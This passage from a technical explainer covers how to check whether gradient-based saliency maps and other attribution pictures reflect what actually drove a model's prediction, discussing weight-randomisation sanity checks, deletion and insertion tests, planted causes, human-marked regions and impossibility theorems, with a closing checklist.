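The lenses described so far translate activations into words. Katz and colleagues' Backward Lens, which splits weight gradients into pairs of vectors, also translates the vectors of the backward pass. They use it to study how training stores new information in the weights.

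In the two-coordinate model, for example, the final residual stream is (2, 1), so softmax gives "spider" a probability of 0.73 and "ant" 0.27. If "spider" is the correct answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at this point is each probability minus its target, or (−0.27, 0.27). Multiplying this gradient by the unembedding matrix ranks "ant" first and "spider" last, because the gradient points towards a higher loss. Training moves the weights the other way, so the word it would promote is at the bottom of the list, or at the top if the reader flips the gradient's sign.

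Projecting the gradient has the same problem with coordinates as the logit lens. Before the exchange, the gradient is (0.27, −0.27), so the same projection puts "spider" first. Someone who reads this layer with the rule that worked at the end would wrongly conclude that training was promoting "ant".

The words in a gradient also depend on the score that started the backward pass. A pass that starts from the logit of "spider" has the gradient (1, 0) at the final layer, which translates as "spider" whatever the prompt was, so finding that word in the gradient is not evidence that the model represented spiders while processing the prompt. If the word appears in the activations of a middle layer, that is at least a reason to run the exchange test.

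## How to test whether a picture shows what drove the prediction

The small-change test confirms that a hook captured the right gradient, but a heatmap made from that gradient may still highlight something the model didn't rely on. Checking for this takes further experiments. Randomising the network's weights comes first because it is quick and can rule out a whole method. Deleting the highlighted parts tests a single picture. Planting a known cause takes longer because it requires training a model. Comparing the picture with regions people have marked comes last because it gives the weakest evidence.

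### Randomise the weights

A picture that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and making the picture again for the same class. If the two pictures look alike, the first is not evidence of anything the network learned.

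Adebayo and colleagues randomised the last layer first and worked back towards the input, making a new map at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest trained. They randomised their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, in 17 steps. The others were small networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing.

The following code runs the first version on a standard ResNet:

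```python
import copy
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

before = make_map(model, image, target).flatten()
scrambled = copy.deepcopy(model)
for name in ["fc", "layer4", "layer3", "layer2", "layer1", "bn1", "conv1"]:
    for module in getattr(scrambled, name).modules():
        if hasattr(module, "reset_parameters"):
            module.reset_parameters()
    after = make_map(scrambled, image, target).flatten()
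    print(name, spearmanr(before, after)[0],
          spearmanr(abs(before), abs(after))[0])
```

The user supplies `make_map`, which attaches its hooks to the network it receives and returns the map as a NumPy array. The code prints two rank correlations with the original map, one using the signed scores and one using their absolute values. The method fails if both correlations are still close to 1 at the end and passes if they are near zero.

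#### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their pictures changed when the network's layers were randomized. The pictures from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in any network, however many layers were randomized. In the original Grad-CAM study, Guided Grad-CAM's pictures helped people identify the better of two networks, but those networks also differed in architecture, and people may have been responding to that difference.

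Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several steps of randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The outline remains because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying them by a trained network's gradient of (3, −2, 1, −4) gives (0, 0, 1, −4), and multiplying them by a random gradient of (−1, 5, −2, 3) gives (0, 0, −2, 3). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, although the scores have opposite signs. A map that shows only the size of each score would hide this difference in sign.

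The choice of similarity measure also affects which methods pass. On structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 scored about as high as those of the two methods that failed. In a 2026 version of the test, Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers and scored the change in the maps as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. Grad-CAM's maps changed less than those of the other four methods in all eight networks, with scores from 0.53 to 0.90. This may be because smooth, coarse maps tend to resemble one another. Nobody has set a threshold for how much a map must change, so the score is most useful for comparing methods on the same network.

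Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradients changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became patchier, but guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit. This version requires the training data and a second training run. It is worth doing when a picture is supposed to show how inputs relate to labels, such as how scans relate to diagnoses.

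#### Why guided backpropagation hardly changes

This is partly because guided backpropagation discards negative signals, which is why it gave (2, 2) for both classes in the three-unit network. The weights behind those signals can also change without affecting its result. Changing unit 2's coefficient from −1 to −5 changes the input gradient from (3, 1) to (7, −3), but guided backpropagation still gives (2, 2).

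*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image whatever the class. A ReLU unit is active when its filter points roughly the same way as the image patch it covers. The average of many active filters points almost exactly along the patch, because their other components cancel. Guided backpropagation adds up only the filters with positive coefficients, so it reproduces every patch. The ordinary gradient also includes filters with negative coefficients, which cancel the component along the patch and leave noise.

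The effect is strong when filters are small. About a thousand filters, each covering three by three pixels in three colours, are enough to reproduce a patch with an error below 0.1. The proof doesn't directly apply to trained weights, but Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 also gave almost the same picture for every class they tried.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a different proof for methods, such as LRP with a positive-weights rule, that multiply the backward signal by matrices without negative entries. Suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two classes start with the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer, the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2). After four, they are (41, 40) and (40, 41), which would look identical in a heatmap. The product of the matrices approaches rank 1 as layers are added, so the heatmap barely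 depends on the layers near the output or on the chosen class.

Guided backpropagation uses the network's actual weights, including the negative ones, so that proof doesn't cover it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points this out and proposes a theory that covers both kinds of method. It also disputes that these methods are inherently insensitive to the top layers. When the researchers removed most of the connections instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a linear layer, the pictures lost much of their content. Ordinary random weights apparently preserve whatever these methods depend on. Even so, a picture that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't show what training achieved.

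#### A criticism of the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, even a random network's map may highlight the object, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers built images with several objects and trained one network to name the digit in each image and another to name the shape. The trained networks' maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps.

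Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because guided backpropagation can show when a network trained to name shapes has learned to ignore digits, even if it can't show which features separate one class from another. For everyday use, it is best to run the randomisation test on images with several objects and to make maps for more than one class.

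Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A method that assigned scores by applying an arbitrary formula to the weights would pass, because new weights would give new scores.

### Delete or restore the highest-scoring parts

If a heatmap is right, removing what it highlights should change the class score more than removing something else. The usual test masks the image in steps, starting with the pixels the heatmap ranks highest, and records the class score after each step. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) describes two common measures. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a low value is good because the class score should fall quickly. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high value is good because the class score should rise quickly.

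Suppose an image has four regions and the class has a probability of 1. Deleting the regions one at a time in the heatmap's order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while deleting them in random order lowers it to an average of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

| Share of the image deleted | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's order | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
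| Random order | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The heatmap passes because its 0.30 is clearly below the random order's 0.50. The 0.30 alone would be weak evidence, since some networks' confidence drops after almost any damage to the image.

The random parts should match the highlighted ones in size and shape. Deleting the area that a Grad-CAM map highlights removes one large patch, whereas deleting random pixels leaves holes all over the picture. Those holes may affect the prediction more or less than a patch would, regardless of whether the explanation is right. One solution is to shift or rotate the heatmap, or use another image's heatmap, and delete the same number of pixels. For a language model, the equivalent is to delete random words of similar length and type.

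The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so a map that gives two regions scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Zhukov and colleagues mention a proposed alternative that correlates each pixel's score with the drop in the class score when that pixel is removed. Deleting in order eventually removes both of two parts that duplicate each other, whereas the leave-one-out comparison for LRP removes only one at a time.

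#### Inputs unlike the training data

The main weakness of deletion tests is that a masked image is unlike anything in the training data. A network that was never trained on images of dogs with grey rectangles over their faces may lower its score because the rectangle looks like a sign or a television, even if it relied on the dog's legs. Cedro and Chlebus cite this as a reason such tests are hard to interpret.

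The simplest precaution is to repeat the test with several fillings, such as a blur, the average colour and a piece of a different photograph. A heatmap that outperforms random deletion with every filling is better supported than one that does so only with black squares. Restoring parts as well as deleting them also helps, because restoration starts from a different kind of unnatural image. In text, replacing a word with another that fits the sentence usually disturbs the model less than deleting it.

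Testing a network's internal parts can avoid some of this problem. Activation patching replaces activations with values from a real prompt, although the combination of old and new activations may still be unusual. Setting activations to zero or removing a direction from them, as in the R-lens ablations, has the same weakness as covering part of an image with a grey rectangle.

Another option is to delete the same parts from the training images and retrain the network, so that masked images are no longer unusual. However, the retrained network may learn to use other evidence. Its accuracy then measures how much information the deleted parts contained, but doesn't show whether the original network used them.

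A deletion test can't replace the randomisation test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* cites findings that many methods insensitive to the weights do well when researchers test them by covering parts of an image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes guided backpropagation as strong on other measures but weak on randomisation. This would be expected if the method redraws the image. Objects have many edges, and covering an object usually lowers its class score, so covering the pixels an edge detector highlights could also lower the score more than covering random pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of an edge detector, which uses no model, looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

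### Plant a known cause

For most predictions, nobody knows the correct heatmap. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on data in which they decide what determines the label, such as the digit-and-shape images. A 2024 benchmark uses planted backdoors instead, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did when they compared lenses.

The test has four steps:

1. Build inputs that contain the cause and at least one distractor that is equally visible.
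2. Train the model, then change only the cause and confirm that the prediction changes. Change only the distractor and confirm that it doesn't.
3. Make the heatmaps and measure how much of the total score falls on the cause.
4. Train a second model on the same inputs with the distractor as the cause, and check that the highlight moves.

The second step is needed because models often learn shortcuts. If every image with a circle is also slightly brighter, the network may use the brightness, and a correct heatmap would then look wrong. The last step guards against methods that highlight the planted object for reasons other than its effect on the prediction, such as its sharp edges.

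A planted cause gives the clearest right answer of all these tests, but only for the model it was planted in. A method that finds a white square in a small digit classifier may miss a subtle texture in a medical scan. Backdoors are also unusually strong causes, because a single feature decides the prediction, whereas an ordinary prediction may combine dozens of weak features. The test is more informative when the test model has the same architecture as the real one and the planted cause resembles the suspected one. For instance, to check whether heatmaps would reveal a hospital's watermark on X-rays, one can add an artificial watermark to half of the training images and retrain the model.

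Very small networks need no training. In the earlier example, where the output always equals x₁, a positive-weights rule still gave two thirds of the score to x₂. Such examples can refute a general claim about a method, but they don't show how often the error occurs in practice.

### Compare with regions that people marked

Many papers judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what a person would point to. The reference may be an outline of the object, a doctor's marking of a lesion or a record of where people looked. Zhukov and colleagues use records of where people looked, assuming that neural networks imitate the human brain. Their "gaze" data came from people who moved a mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture, without trying to classify it.

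A heatmap can match the marked location of an object without showing what drove the prediction, because the network may have used the object's surroundings, as Draelos and Carin argued about localisation. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame makes a good control, since it can also score well when photographers tend to centre their subjects.

Disagreement is more useful. If a heatmap passes the deletion test but highlights the wrong part of the picture, the network may be relying on something it shouldn't, as in the study of doctors and nurses.

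#### A study of larger and smaller models

In a May 2026 study, Cedro and Chlebus asked whether larger models have heatmaps that match human markings better. They compared 11 image classifiers, with between 7 million and 303 million weights, using five explanation methods and three datasets. The datasets were photographs of cats and dogs, X-rays of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and chest X-rays on which clinicians had marked areas of COVID-19 infection. They trained each model three times and applied the explanation methods to 200 test images each time.

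The main measure is the share of top-ranked pixels that lie inside the marked region. If the region has 5,000 pixels, the score is the share of the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. The baseline is a random map, whose average score equals the share of the image that the region covers.

| Dataset | Region's share of the image | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
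| COVID-19 | 18.1% | 25–30% | 20–24% | 20–35% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 32–37% | 33–36% | 31–46% |
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 1.4–3.3% | 1.8–3.2% | 0.9–2.4% |

Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Most of the maps did only slightly better than chance, although nearly all the models classified the first two datasets almost perfectly.

Model size made little difference. Of 90 comparisons between models of the same family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest model did best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the significant differences were small. Pretraining on other images didn't consistently help either. Scores were better with it in 15 of 60 comparisons, equal or worse in another 15, and not significantly different in the remaining 30.

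The pneumothorax models distinguished healthy from diseased patients fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that these models may use evidence outside the marked region, in which case they could fail at another hospital. But the marked regions are so small that a map that is off by a few pixels scores close to zero. Deleting these regions would better test whether the models' predictions depend on them.

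The Grad-CAM results for vision transformers need particular caution, because Cedro and Chlebus recorded the maps at a point where the patch gradients may be zero. Consistent with this, the scores were close to chance (20 per cent on COVID-19 and 31 per cent on pets), and the maps barely changed when they shuffled the image's pixels. The scores may reflect the recording point more than the size of the model.

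The study is good evidence that a larger model's heatmaps aren't automatically closer to human markings. It can't show whether larger models' heatmaps are less faithful, because the markings don't show what any of the models used.

#### Stability as a substitute

When no human reference exists, Zhukov and colleagues suggest measuring stability. They add noise or blur to an image and divide the change in the heatmap by the change in the image. A smaller ratio counts as better. For several kinds of damage, this measure agreed with the comparison to human gaze. But a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable without showing what drove any prediction. A network's behaviour can also change sharply between two similar images, and a faithful heatmap should then change too.

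### What a theorem rules out

Some questions can't be answered from certain heatmaps, even if the activations and gradients are recorded perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

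Two models with a single feature illustrate the problem, using a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A computes 2x. Model B rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 2 per unit of x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 2 in both. But raising x to 1.1 raises A's output to 2.2 and lowers B's to 1.8. Someone who took the positive score to mean that increasing the feature raises the output would be wrong about B. The gradients at the input, 2 for A and −2 for B, distinguish the models.

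The theorem generalises this to any two ways a model might behave in a range around the input, such as rising and falling. For any rule that uses the feature's score to tell the two apart, the worst-case success rates on models of each kind sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that can bend between the range and the baseline, as B does at 0.5. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and most methods give the right answer.

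The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that over a small enough range, the gradient perfectly separates models that respond to a feature from models that barely respond to it. Methods that are complete and linear fail even over that range, because their scores also depend on the distant baseline. Over a wider range, the gradient can fail too. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM either, because it isn't complete, but that doesn't make it reliable.

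The result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors in simple functions and trained networks. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the actual slope at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections, then tested whether the scores could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tables, but on images every method was near chance.

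The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels at a time, changing one by up to a tenth of its range. But people use heatmaps to judge whole regions, and a single pixel seldom matters much to a classifier. The theorem also extends to groups of features, however, so testing regions instead of pixels doesn't remove the problem in principle.

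#### What task-specific tests can still answer

The user can answer these questions by running the model. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, one changes the feature at random many times within the range of interest and checks whether the output moves. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If δ is the size of the range, ε the smallest effect worth detecting and L the steepest slope the model can have, then n runs detect an effect of that size with a probability of at least

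1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With a slope limit of 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each run has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect, so five runs give a 92 per cent chance. For ten pixels that can vary together, such as a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to raise the chance above 90 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions, which a heatmap can help identify.

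*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking features that carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that stays the same across retraining must be wrong about at least one model, unless it leaves the features tied. The core proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The result matters when someone uses a heatmap from one network to claim that a feature is important for the task in general, but explaining one prediction by one network doesn't require stability across retraining.

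A developer can also train a model so that its heatmaps mislead.

### A checklist for readers

Someone shown a picture of what drove a prediction can ask its author:

1. Which output score, layer and method does the picture use, and with what baseline or rules?
2. How confident was the model, and how large were the scores before rescaling?
3. Did the recorded gradient pass the small-change test?
4. Does the picture change with random weights, and does it change for another class?
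5. Does deleting the highlighted part change the score more than deleting other parts of the same size and shape, whatever the filling?
6. Has the method found a planted cause in a similar model?
7. How many layers, methods and examples did the author try before choosing this picture?
8. What exactly does the author claim, and did anyone test that claim by changing the input or an internal part and running the model again?
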